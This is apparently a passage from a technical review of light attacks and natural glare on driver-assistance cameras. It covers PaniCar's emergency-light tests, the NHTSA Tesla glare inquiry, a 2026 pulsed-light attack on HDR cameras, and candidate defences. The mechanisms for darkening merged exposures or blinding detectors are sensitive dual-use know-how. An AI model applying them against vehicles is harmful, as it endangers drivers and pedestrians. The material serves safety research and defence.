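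### Retraining on asymmetric roads

Lou and colleagues proposed training the model further on the scenes it handles badly. They trained the finished MapTR for another 10 passes through the 2,471 asymmetric training frames, then tested it on the same 100 evaluation scenes.

Retraining raised the model's average precision for road boundaries without a flashlight from 48.9 to 52.7, a gain of 3.8 points, although the text gives 5.2. With the road-straightening flashlight, the retrained model scored 46.7, compared with about 40 for the original. Unreachable frames under the flashlight fell from 44 to 33 per cent, and unsafe ones from 26 to 21 per cent. (The text gives the drop in unsafe frames as 3 points instead of 5, and the main results put the original unsafe rate at 27 per cent.) Retraining helped much less against the printed board, where unreachable frames fell from 44 to 41 per cent and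 unsafe ones rose from 17 to 18 per cent.

Retraining helped against the flashlight, but the rate of unreachable frames stayed above the original model's 27 per cent with no lamp. The researchers did not report planning failures for the retrained model without a lamp, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is resistance to blinding and how much is a better map. They also did not report its accuracy on symmetric roads, which are the majority. Training only on forks and merges could make a model draw turns on these roads that do not exist.

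Another approach is to give the model a second source of information about the road's shape. *ReSMap* (2026) describes a model that uses satellite images as well as camera pictures. With all camera pictures removed, it still had a mean average precision of 40.1, about the same as the camera-only model MapTracker with all its pictures (40.3). The published results do not include a test with a lamp, which leaves the camera working but gives the model a misleading picture.

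## Glare from emergency lights and low sun, without an attacker

Cameras on ordinary roads face dazzling light that nobody has aimed at them, such as the flashing lights of a parked police car. In *PaniCar*, Elad Feldman of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues tested whether object detectors still find a car when lights like these are on. They measured detection directly and used real lamps instead of digitally added spots.

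### What the flashing did to detection scores

The researchers mounted emergency lights on a car and filmed it with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products. Five were dashboard cameras with warning functions. The other two were the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a camera from a company they call "manufacturer C". They then ran four widely used object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recorded frames. They did not have access to Tesla's own detector, so the Tesla results show only how public detectors perform on footage from its camera. A Tesla might do better or worse.

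In one Tesla recording, a white Honda Civic stood with its emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The detectors' confidence scores for the car were steady above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights were on, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. Software normally ignores objects that score below a set threshold, often around 0.5, so the car could disappear from some frames.

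In the study's most striking example, SSD gave the car a confidence score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The researchers chose the first frame at random but describe the second only as one in which the score was 0.03, so it is probably close to the worst case. The example shows that the score can briefly fall almost to zero, but not how often this happens.

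In another test, the researchers used a dashboard camera to film 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a blue-and-red set. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN gave the car a confidence score above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames. With the blue-and-red lights, the score fell below 0.4 in about 20 per cent of frames. At 24 frames a second, a system with a threshold of 0.4 would miss the car in almost five frames every second.

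The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second with the blue lights on. A light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded the same rhythm, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the changes. Each cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres.

Many driving systems add a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next and could bridge a short gap. The researchers tried three trackers with Faster R-CNN and found that none made up for the drops in confidence scores. But a tracker can keep following an object through a few low-scoring frames, so the test does not establish that a driving system would lose track of the car.

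### Why darkness made it worse

To test the effect of ambient light, the researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta ten times with a Samsung phone 5 metres away, at 15-minute intervals, as daylight faded. All four detectors kept high scores in ample daylight or when the emergency lights were off, but their scores became unstable when it was dark and the lights were on. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the darkest. Even 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so the detector might not have missed the car in this test.

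The brightest reported level, 160,000 lux, is probably too high. Sunlight above the atmosphere is only about 130,000 lux, and the ten recordings covered just over two hours before dark, when the sun is already fairly low. The error would not affect the trend from light to dark.

Much of this trend probably comes from the longer exposures that cameras use at night, which also record more stray light from the lamps. A separate test on the phone supports this explanation, because Faster R-CNN's scores became less stable as the researchers lengthened the exposure from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second.

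Raising the phone's ISO setting, which controls amplification, instead made the scores steadier. This is surprising, because amplification brightens the car and the haze equally. The phone may have shortened its exposure to compensate, but the researchers do not say whether they held the exposure time fixed. Changing the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference.

### Distance and the size of the car

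The researchers also filmed the Fiesta from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres. Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 metres and fell at shorter and longer distances. In its lowest-scoring frames at 3 and 30 metres, it did not detect the car at all. The researchers attribute the close-range result to saturation and the long-range result to the lights hiding a car that is already small in the picture.

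As the distance in the test increased from 3 to 30 metres, the light reaching the lens should have fallen to a hundredth of its initial level, and the car shrank from 74 to 0.9 per cent of the picture. A weaker haze can hide a smaller car, so detection does not necessarily improve steadily with distance from the lamp. The peak at 10 metres probably depends on the phone's field of view and the car's size as well as on the lamp.

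Even 30 metres is a short distance in which to stop, for a driver or a braking system. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, not counting reaction time. The study therefore shows how detectors behave when it may already be too late to stop, but not whether they would have detected the car earlier.

### Coloured flashes and steady white light

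A flashing lamp leaves some frames with little glare, in which the detector can find the car again. A steady white LED leaves no such gaps, but it gives auto-exposure time to settle. In the 2015 Mobileye test, the picture took between 0.37 and 1.67 seconds to begin recovering after a white LED came on. A lamp that flashes every 0.77 seconds could change again before a camera like that had adapted. Whether a steady lamp would be more or less harmful than a flashing one depends on how much of the car is still visible once the exposure settles.

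Coloured light fills fewer of the sensor's pixels than white light does. In the phone tests, though, blue, yellow and red emergency lights all made Faster R-CNN's scores similarly unstable, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one particular colour. The researchers did not report the lamps' intensities, so the test cannot show whether a white lamp of equal strength would have a larger effect. Differences in brightness could also explain why the blue-and-red lights caused more missed detections than the blue ones.

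The emergency lamps were on the roof of the car that the detector had to find, so their white patch was always close to the car and their light coloured its bodywork. The researchers think this colouring lowered the scores, and they show that the car's colours differed between the frames that scored 0.98 and 0.03. But those frames also differed in saturation and haze, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of colour. A white lamp beside the road might hide a pedestrian standing next to it while leaving the car's colours almost unchanged.

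### Removing the flare from the picture

Software that removes lens flare from photographs did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four existing methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. Faster R-CNN's average score was 0.63 on the untreated videos and between 0.44 and 0.59 after flare removal. YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, averaged 0.50 on the untreated videos and between 0.30 and 0.51 after flare removal. A picture that looks cleaner to a person can therefore be just as hard for a detector, or even harder. Three of the methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per picture, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

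The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, combines flare removal with retraining. One network removes the flare, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night-time pictures with artificial emergency lights, examines the result. The original detector examines the untreated picture, and a final step combines the two sets of detections. The table gives average scores on the YouTube videos, with the share of detections that scored above 0.5 in brackets.

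| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.48 (46%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.46 (39%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

Retraining produced nearly all the gain for Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv3 needed both steps for a large improvement. SSD got worse with either step alone and improved only modestly with both. The study's headline gain of 0.20 in average confidence covers only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

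Higher confidence is useful only if the detector does not also become more confident about things that are not there, and we cannot rule this out from the table because the researchers did not report false detections. Their claim that the system runs in real time is also incomplete. On the slower of two graphics cards, flare removal and the retrained YOLOv3 together took 26 milliseconds per picture, but the full design also runs the original detector, which should need about 21 milliseconds more. The system would then process only about 21 frames a second, unless the car had enough computing power to run the original detector in parallel.

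### The 16 Tesla crashes

*PaniCar* began with a real safety problem and cites 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers write that the risk of missed detections "has already led to" these crashes. But in their disclaimer, they warn that their findings may not match the technical causes of the crashes, because they had no access to Tesla's detectors, the crash footage or the full investigation reports.

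Flashing lights may have contributed to the crashes, but the crashes could have happened without them. Driver-assistance systems have had trouble with stationary vehicles partly because many ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Emergency vehicles at the roadside usually have their lights on, so the lights would be present in most such crashes even if they played no part. A better test would compare how often the same system hits stationary vehicles with and without flashing lights, under otherwise similar conditions.

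The researchers acknowledge that earlier accounts identified driver distraction as a primary cause. In its investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also examined whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, Teslarati reported.

When the researchers told NHTSA about their results, it replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to scenes with flashing emergency lights. This reply supports a wider problem but does not identify glare as the cause. Tesla thanked the researchers and said that adversarial changes to a car's surroundings were outside its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws.

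### Sun glare and the US investigation

NHTSA has also investigated crashes in which glare may have impaired Tesla's cameras. According to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), the agency opened this inquiry in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision and uses only cameras to monitor the road.

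The central question is whether FSD detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect this and warn the driver. By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes. In those that investigators had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

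Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera's problems with glare. If this means using the sensor's readings before the image signal processor compresses them, it could preserve some detail, but it could not restore saturated pixels or remove stray light.

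NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes involved glare as opposed to fog or dust. The crashes that did are weak evidence about lamps, because the sun is much stronger. On a clear day, the sun at 10 degrees above the horizon puts roughly 40,000 lux on a lens facing it, about 2,000 times the estimate for the 2025 flashlight at 20 metres. If the road receives 10,000 lux, the haze 300 pixels from the sun's image is nearly three times as bright as the road in the earlier stray-light model. The glare also lasts as long as the car faces the sun, whereas a car soon passes a roadside lamp.

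We cannot work out from the reported crashes how often the warning software fails, because when it warns the driver in time to avoid a collision, there is no crash to report. NHTSA also believes that some crashes may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) described this as the last investigative stage, and Carrier Management (2026) reported that it could lead to a recall. In the document that opened this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency raised concerns about the updated warning software as well as the original. It planned to examine six more recent incidents.

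In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA then asked for data that could show how well the software monitors its cameras. The agency requested the number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases, and the conditions that the system cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in glare.

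A warning also has to get the driver's attention. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known the software was impaired or that they needed to intervene. It asked Tesla to explain why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requested material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

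Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document and details of the crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

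## The 2026 test of pulsed light on cameras that merge exposures

The emergency lights in *PaniCar* made detection scores rise and fall about 1.3 times a second, so each cycle spanned many pictures. In September 2026, Domeke and colleagues published *Lights, Camera, Attack*, which tested much faster pulses. Such pulses can change the light between the exposures that an HDR camera merges into one picture. They tested the pulses in a simulation, on seven ordinary cameras, and on a driver-assistance device in a parked car. They also shone steady light at the seven cameras for comparison, and those results matter most for judging an ordinary white LED.

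### How added light can darken a merged picture

A camera that merges exposures might take a long, a medium and a short one. Dividing a pixel's reading by the exposure time gives an estimate of how bright that part of the scene is. In the model that Domeke and colleagues use, the camera then takes a weighted average of the estimates:

Ê = Σ wⱼ (Iⱼ / Δtⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Iⱼ is the pixel's reading in exposure j, Δtⱼ is the length of that exposure, and wⱼ is its weight. In steady light, the estimates agree apart from noise. If a pulse adds brightness E_f to exposure k alone, the average becomes

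Ê′ = Ê + (wₖ / Σ wⱼ) E_f

For example, suppose a patch of road has a true brightness of 450 units, the three exposures have equal weights and the pulse adds 6,000 units to one of them. The merged value is then 2,450 units.

The pulse raises the merged value, so any darkening has to come from a later step. Tone mapping compresses the merged values into the much smaller range of the final picture. If the inflated values raise the software's estimate of the whole scene's brightness, it darkens the whole picture, including areas that the pulse hardly reached.

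A steady lamp can trigger the same response, though, because it adds E_f to every exposure and so raises the merged value by the full E_f. A pulse that adds E_f to a single exposure raises it by no more than that. This part of the model therefore explains how a lamp can darken a merged picture, but not why pulses should darken it more than steady light.

The paper's other explanation, saturation, fits pulses better. Merging software may give saturated readings little or no weight. If a pulse saturates part of the long exposure, the camera has to build that part of the picture from the shorter exposures, which collect very little light at night.

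The loss is easiest to see in cameras that blend the exposures directly, without first estimating brightness. Suppose a patch of road has a grey level of 100 in the long exposure, 25 in the medium one and 3 in the short one, with weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The blended level is about 84. If a pulse whites out the long exposure and the software discards it, the other two exposures share all the weight and the level falls to about 20. A steady lamp strong enough to white out the long exposure would also brighten the other two, which would offset some of the loss.

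Which of these effects occurs depends on software that camera makers rarely publish, so Domeke and colleagues measured only the finished pictures.

Ordinary LEDs can also confuse a camera in this way. *ISET-LFM* (2026) explains that flicker above 90 times a second looks steady to people but not on video. *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal* (2020) models the incorrect light levels that such lamps can cause in cameras, including those that merge exposures.

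Some car sensors, such as the one in OMNIVISION's *OX03H10 3-Megapixel Product Brief* (2025), capture their full dynamic range in a single exposure, leaving no gap between exposures for an attacker to exploit with a pulse. Domeke and colleagues do not expect their method to transfer directly to these sensors.

### The simulated lamp

The researchers simulated a room 50 metres wide in the 3D graphics program Blender, with matt surfaces and light from above. They scored each merged picture against one with the lamp off. Negative scores mean darkening, but they are not strictly percentages of brightness, because the scale continues below −100 per cent, where the picture is almost black.

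The table gives the scores for a lamp 4 metres away, level with the camera and pointing straight at it.

| Lamp power | Score at night | Score by day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 W | −15.1% | +0.7% |
| 4 W | −24.4% | +1.1% |
| 8 W | −40.3% | +1.8% |
| 12 W | −54.6% | +2.4% |
| 20 W | −80.2% | +3.5% |

Raising the power from 2 to 20 watts made the effect a little over five times as large, both at night and by day. But the daytime effect was a slight brightening, and even at 20 watts it was much smaller than the darkening that 2 watts caused at night.

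The researchers kept the lamp at 12 watts and varied its distance from 2 to 20 metres and its aiming angle up to 45 degrees to either side. The effect was strongest at close range with the lamp pointing almost straight at the camera, and dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. The picture went almost black only at night, while by day the change stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest settings.

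The 10-metre figure applies only to this lamp. Under the inverse-square law, a 12-watt lamp at 10 metres gives the camera about as much light as a 2-watt lamp at 4 metres, which scored −15.1 per cent. The range of the effect therefore depends on the lamp's strength and on how much darkening counts as a failure.

The lamp's height made less difference. At night, the 12-watt lamp scored −54.6 per cent at the camera's height of 1.5 metres above the floor, −46.6 per cent at 0.5 metres and −45.3 per cent at 3 metres. Raising the lamp to 3 metres also moves it farther from the camera, but this reduces the light reaching the camera by only 12 per cent, which by the trend in the table would bring the score to about −50 per cent. If the lamp stayed horizontal, its beam pointed about 20 degrees away from the camera, which may explain the rest of the difference.

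The simulated lamp was always 10 centimetres wide. The room's surfaces and a thin haze in the air scattered some of the light, but Domeke and colleagues describe no scattering inside the lens. According to the earlier estimates, scattering in the lens is the main way a small lamp affects parts of the picture far from its image.

### Steady light and random flashing as controls

The seven cameras in the laboratory test were a phone, a compact camera, two home security cameras and three camera boards for the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. None was a car camera. The researchers placed a 2-watt flashlight 2 metres from each camera in a dim room and recorded images under four conditions: no lamp, steady light, flashing at random frequencies, and the pulses under test. They set the steady light to give the same reading as the pulses on a light meter next to the camera. Light meters generally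 average over rapid pulses, so the two probably matched in average brightness but not in peak brightness.

These controls separate the effect of the light's timing from the effect of its brightness. If steady light had darkened the pictures just as much, the study would have been another test of glare. Without the controls, a reader might assume that any white LED of the same strength would turn a picture black.

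That assumption was wrong for the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a security camera. The picture's median brightness, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 in steady light and 81.5 under random flashing. Under the test pulses it was 9.0, slightly darker than with no lamp. The pulses also made the camera switch on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, as it does when it detects too little light. It never did so in ten trials with steady light or ten with random flashing.

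The next table compares the pulses with each control. Domeke and colleagues call a frame severely darkened if it lost at least 50 per cent of its brightness relative to the control, and extremely darkened if it lost at least 80 per cent. The last two columns give the shares of severely and extremely darkened frames.

| Camera | Median change from steady light | Median change from random flashing | Darkened frames, against steady light | Darkened frames, against random flashing |
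|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | +10.4% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 25.1%, 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | −46.8% | 33.7%, 33.7% | 33.5%, 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | +162.3% | 0%, 0% | 19.7%, 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | +4.3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | −6.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | −5.2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
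| Raspberry Pi HQ (not HDR) | −41.5% | +269.4% | 27.0%, 1.0% | 30.3%, 6.3% |

On the iPhone and the Wyze, nearly every frame that lost half its brightness lost at least 80 per cent, so the picture tended either to go dark or to stay bright. The iPhone's median is positive only because slightly fewer than half of its frames were dark. The summary figures do not show whether dark and bright frames alternated or the picture stayed dark for long stretches. This would matter in a car, because a tracker can cope with a single missing frame much more easily than with several seconds of darkness.

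Four of the seven cameras typically gave a much brighter picture under pulsed light than under steady light. This may be because auto-exposure can settle on a short exposure in steady light but may not do so when the light keeps changing. An ordinary white LED may therefore also pose a risk when it is steady, because it may leave the rest of the scene darker than a pulsed one does.

Averages over the whole picture can also hide local damage. On the onn camera, the pulses changed overall brightness by less than 5 per cent compared with steady light, but they made the area around the target 22 per cent darker and cut its contrast with the background by almost half.

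The researchers included the Raspberry Pi HQ, which takes single exposures, to check whether the effect depended on HDR. The pulses severely darkened 27 to 30 per cent of its frames, while three of the six HDR or HDR-related cameras had no severely darkened frames. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures. One possible cause is that most sensors read one row at a time, so a pulse can brighten some rows and miss others. Another is that auto-exposure may react to the changing light.

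Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case for HDR on extreme darkening, which reached at most 6.3 per cent on the HQ camera. That is a real difference from the iPhone and the Wyze, but the researchers could not observe those two cameras' internal processing. A better test would use one camera with HDR on and off, because cameras also differ in their lenses, sensors and exposure controls.

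### Distance, angle, strength and room light

The researchers then varied the conditions for the iPhone and the Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3. These tests compared using a pulsed lamp to using no lamp, so they measure the combined effect of the light and its timing. The table gives the median change, in brightness units.

| What varied | Settings | iPhone 16 Pro | Camera Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
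| Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 m | +60.6, +28.9, +16.9, +12.6 | +2.8, +0.7, +0.3, +0.4 |
| Aiming angle | 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° | +60.6, +41.2, +17.5, +14.7 | +2.8, +1.9, +0.5, +0.5 |
| Lamp setting | 25, 50, 100% | +39.2, +52.6, +32.9 | +2.2, +0.7, +2.6 |
| Room light | 0, 27.3, 239 lux | +60.4, −6.1, −4.5 | +6.0, +1.0, −0.1 |

Nearly all the changes are positive, meaning the lamp made the typical picture brighter, whereas the simulated night scenes got darker. If the flashlight's 2-watt rating were its optical power, the lens would receive as much light from it at 2 metres as from a simulated 8-watt lamp at 4 metres, which scored −40.3 per cent. The laboratory results support the simulation's finding that the effect weakens with distance and angle, but they do not confirm how much a real camera's picture would darken.

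On the iPhone, the change shrank almost fivefold between 2 and 8 metres, although by the inverse-square law the light should fall 16-fold. Tone compression can account for much of the gap. In the formula that Narasimman and Alphones use, a 16-fold drop in light lowers a pixel's value only about 3.5-fold. The physical tests stopped at 8 metres, so they can't confirm the simulation's sharp drop beyond 10 metres.

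Turning the beam 10 degrees away reduced the change by about a third on both cameras. Turning it 20 degrees reduced the change by more than two-thirds, and 30 degrees reduced it barely more. Either the weaker ring of light around a flashlight's main beam or light reflected by the room would produce this pattern. Domeke and colleagues also attribute the result to "off-axis placement". If they moved the flashlight to the side instead of turning it in place, the field angle changed as well.

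The lamp's strength had no consistent effect on either camera. The researchers attribute this to automatic exposure and tone mapping, but chance may also have played a part, because the number of videos they report implies one recording with the lamp and one without for each setting. The iPhone's change at full strength was 32.9 units in the strength test but 60.6 in the distance test, apparently under the same conditions. That gap is larger than any difference between the three lamp settings, so the strength test can't show whether a stronger lamp has a larger effect.

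Changing the iPhone's frame rate also gave no steady trend.

Room light had the clearest effect. At 27.3 lux, the lamp slightly darkened the iPhone's picture, by 6.1 units, instead of brightening it. This light level is close to the 31 lux of street lighting in the earlier road example, so the results at 0 lux may greatly overstate the change in overall brightness on a lit street. The researchers did not test the conditions on an unlit road, where a car's headlights brighten the area ahead but leave the background dark. Even if the average brightness changes little, a white patch could still hide a pedestrian, because the patch may cover only a tiny part of the picture.

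### The parked car

For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a windshield-mounted device with three cameras that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The car stayed parked outdoors. The researchers aimed the 2-watt flashlight straight at the camera from 3 metres directly in front of it, at a height of 1.5 metres. They called this a favourable arrangement for a stress test. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second.

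They compared recordings with and without the pulses, measuring brightness in the areas around a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian.

| Area measured | Median brightness change | Lowest brightness change | Severely darkened frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | +234.2% | −61.8% | 23% |
| Speed-limit sign | +101.9% | +21.4% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | +305.3% | +204.4% | 0% |

The cone and the sign were in the same 100 frames. In 23 of these, the area around the cone lost at least half its brightness, while the sign was brighter than normal in every frame. The picture as a whole never darkened severely. In the trials without a specific target, the whole picture became 63.5 to 73 per cent brighter at the median. This suggests that the surroundings were dim, although the researchers give no light reading.

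They also measured how well each object stood out, using the contrast-to-noise ratio:

CNR = |T − B| / √(σ_T² + σ_B²)

T and B are the average brightness of the target area and the background, and the σ terms measure how much the brightness varies within each. This ratio fell by up to 90.8 per cent for the cone, while its median rose by 313 per cent for the pedestrian.

The rise does not mean the pedestrian was easier to see. Suppose the target area has an average brightness of 40, the background averages 60, and the brightness in each varies by 10. The ratio is 1.4. If glare turns the target area almost uniformly white, with an average of 250 and a variation of 2, and raises the background's average to 90, the ratio rises to 15.7 even though the pedestrian has disappeared. Domeke and colleagues reported glare and a dark horizontal band in the pedestrian pictures and treated the result as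 a loss of local visibility.

The pulses also changed openpilot's display. It showed a green path when the road was open and a red one when an object was ahead, but no path under the pulses. The researchers call the red path "blocked", but openpilot can also colour its path by planned acceleration, so red may only have meant that it planned to brake. The path may have been missing because the software failed to plan a route, or because it detected that the picture was unreliable and withheld the path, which would be the safer response.

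Domeke and colleagues state that they have not established a failure of detection, planning or control in openpilot. They did not observe whether the software detected the cone, the sign or the pedestrian, or what it planned internally, and it could not steer or brake because the car was parked. They also did not test whether radar or lidar would have made up for the damaged picture.

The trial also had no control with steady or randomly flashing light. The lamp was off in the recordings without pulses. A steady white LED in the same place might have caused the same glare and removed the path from the display, so the driving test cannot show whether the timing of the light mattered.

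The device's image sensor makes the result harder to interpret. The comma 3X uses the OX03C10, whose split-pixel design is one of those that the researchers say reduce the timing gap. *ISETHDR* (2024), a set of simulated driving scenes, models a sensor of this general type that merges three captures, two from the large photodiode at different levels of amplification and one from the small photodiode. OMNIVISION's *OX03C10 2.5-megapixel product brief* (2024) lists modes that add a fourth capture, staggered in time. Domeke and colleagues do not say which mode the device used. If it used only the three captures, ordinary glare or the row-by-row readout would be a more likely cause of the damage than a mismatch between successive exposures.

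### Rejecting the corrupted exposure

As a defence, Domeke and colleagues proposed a filter that compares each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference before the camera merges the exposures. If one exposure differs too much, the filter excludes it or gives it almost no weight, and the camera builds the picture from the others.

The filter was tested on simulated night scenes with three exposures each, the long one deliberately corrupted. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median deviation from the correct brightness fell from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent.

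The test conditions were easy for the filter, which could reject at most one exposure, because only the long exposure was ever corrupted. The researchers did not test corruption of the short or medium exposure, corruption of several exposures at once, or sequences of more than three exposures. If a pulse corrupted two exposures, the filter would still leave at least one of them in the merge.

A camera on the road also has no clean version of the same scene for comparison. It would have to use recent pictures, which can differ sharply from the current one when the car leaves a tunnel or meets oncoming headlights. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harmless changes in light could trigger the filter. The camera would then reject a good exposure and lose part of its dynamic range just when a wide range is needed.

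The filter would probably do little against a steady white LED, because steady light affects all the exposures and leaves no single outlier to remove. Protection against steady light depends more on the sensor's dynamic range and on how the camera sets its exposure.

The prototype also added about 109 milliseconds to each picture. A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in that time, and a camera running at 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds per frame. The researchers had not optimised the code, and a version built into the image processor could be much faster.

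The researchers suggested two further defences but tested neither. Small random changes in the camera's timing would make it harder for pulses to keep hitting the same exposure, but could disrupt systems that need pictures at regular intervals. Light from the camera's own infrared lamp or spotlight would make the injected light weaker relative to the scene, as brighter room lights did in the laboratory.

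## Defences and what tests of them have shown

After their 2015 experiments, Petit and colleagues proposed, but did not test, three ways to protect driving cameras: extra cameras with overlapping views, an infrared filter that the car can switch on and off, and lenses that darken in strong light. They warned that most such changes make a camera bigger and more expensive, a problem for carmakers with little space and tight budgets. Later researchers have tested high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, software that recognises blinding, and systems that combine cameras with lidar or radar.

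### Extra cameras, filters and darkening lenses

A second camera helps most against a narrow beam. The laser in the 2015 test could reach only one lens at a time, so another camera would have kept working. Petit and colleagues expected a second camera to help less against a military dazzler, whose beam can be 12 centimetres wide. An LED beam is usually much wider. The flashlight in the 2025 road test had a 40-degree beam, which at 10 metres is about 7 metres across, wider than any car. It partly hid a turn from two cameras at once.

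Two cameras that receive the same light can still complement each other if they are far enough apart. Suppose a lamp 10 metres ahead hides a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. With the 6-millimetre lens from the earlier examples, a second camera 10 centimetres to the side would show the pedestrian only 13 pixels from the lamp, while one 1.2 metres to the side would show a gap of 160 pixels. At night, the white patch around a 1,000-candela lamp 10 metres away reaches about 48 pixels from its centre, so only the camera 1.2 metres to the side would show the pedestrian outside the patch. Haze could still lower the contrast in both pictures.

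Using more than one camera requires space, careful calibration and software to combine the pictures. According to Petit and colleagues, the cameras must also take pictures at the same moment and with the same exposure. Matching the exposures could weaken the protection, because a lamp that dazzled one camera would then darken the other's picture too.

The switchable filter counters infrared lamps. An electromagnet moves it into place by day and removes it at night, when infrared light helps the camera see. The camera could also apply the filter whenever it detected jamming, but Petit and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might exploit this by making the filter switch repeatedly. The filter does nothing against a white LED, because it lets visible light through.

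Darkening lenses work like glasses that turn dark in sunlight, and leave the picture unchanged in dim conditions. Petit and colleagues gave the example of vanadium-doped zinc telluride, which filters light between 630 and 1,300 nanometres. That range covers the red laser and the infrared lamps, but most of a white LED's light has shorter wavelengths.

Even a material that worked across the visible range would have limited use in the proposed positions, inside the lens or in a coating on it. Light from the lamp and the rest of the scene overlaps there, so the material would dim the whole picture, much as a shorter exposure does. The lamp might also be too weak to trigger the material, because the 1,000-candela lamp puts 250 lux on a lens 2 metres away, compared with roughly 40,000 lux from a low sun. A layer close to the sensor could work better, because the lamp's image receives about 100,000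 lux there and the layer could darken only that spot. It would not remove stray light that had already spread across the picture.

### HDR and image processing

Kühr and colleagues tested HDR as a defence in a small experiment. They placed a real stop sign 10 metres from a Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 Wide. The laser of a commercial rangefinder, just below the sign, shone into the camera. They then ran an object detector on the pictures, with these confidence scores:

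| Object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
| Reference stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building, mistaken for a train | Not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

With HDR on, the detector recognised the stop sign again, but it still reported a train that wasn't there, with a confidence score almost as high as the sign's.

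The test covers a single scene and uses a laser, so it is weak evidence of how well HDR would work against an LED. The laser saturated many red pixels around the sign whether HDR was on or off. Green and blue were stronger in the HDR picture, and Kühr and colleagues suggest this colour difference allowed the detector to find the sign. A white LED can saturate all three colours, which would leave HDR less to recover close to the lamp.

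HDR sensors are already common in cars, so many carmakers would not need new hardware for this defence. But merging exposures can distort moving objects and leaves the camera vulnerable to pulsed light. Domeke and colleagues proposed rejecting the corrupted exposure, but tested this remedy only in simulation.

Defences that act after the sensor have had mixed results. In *PaniCar*, flare removal alone mostly failed, but retraining helped some detectors. Retraining also helped the 2025 map model. Both defences need extra computing or training data.

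### Detecting that a camera is blinded

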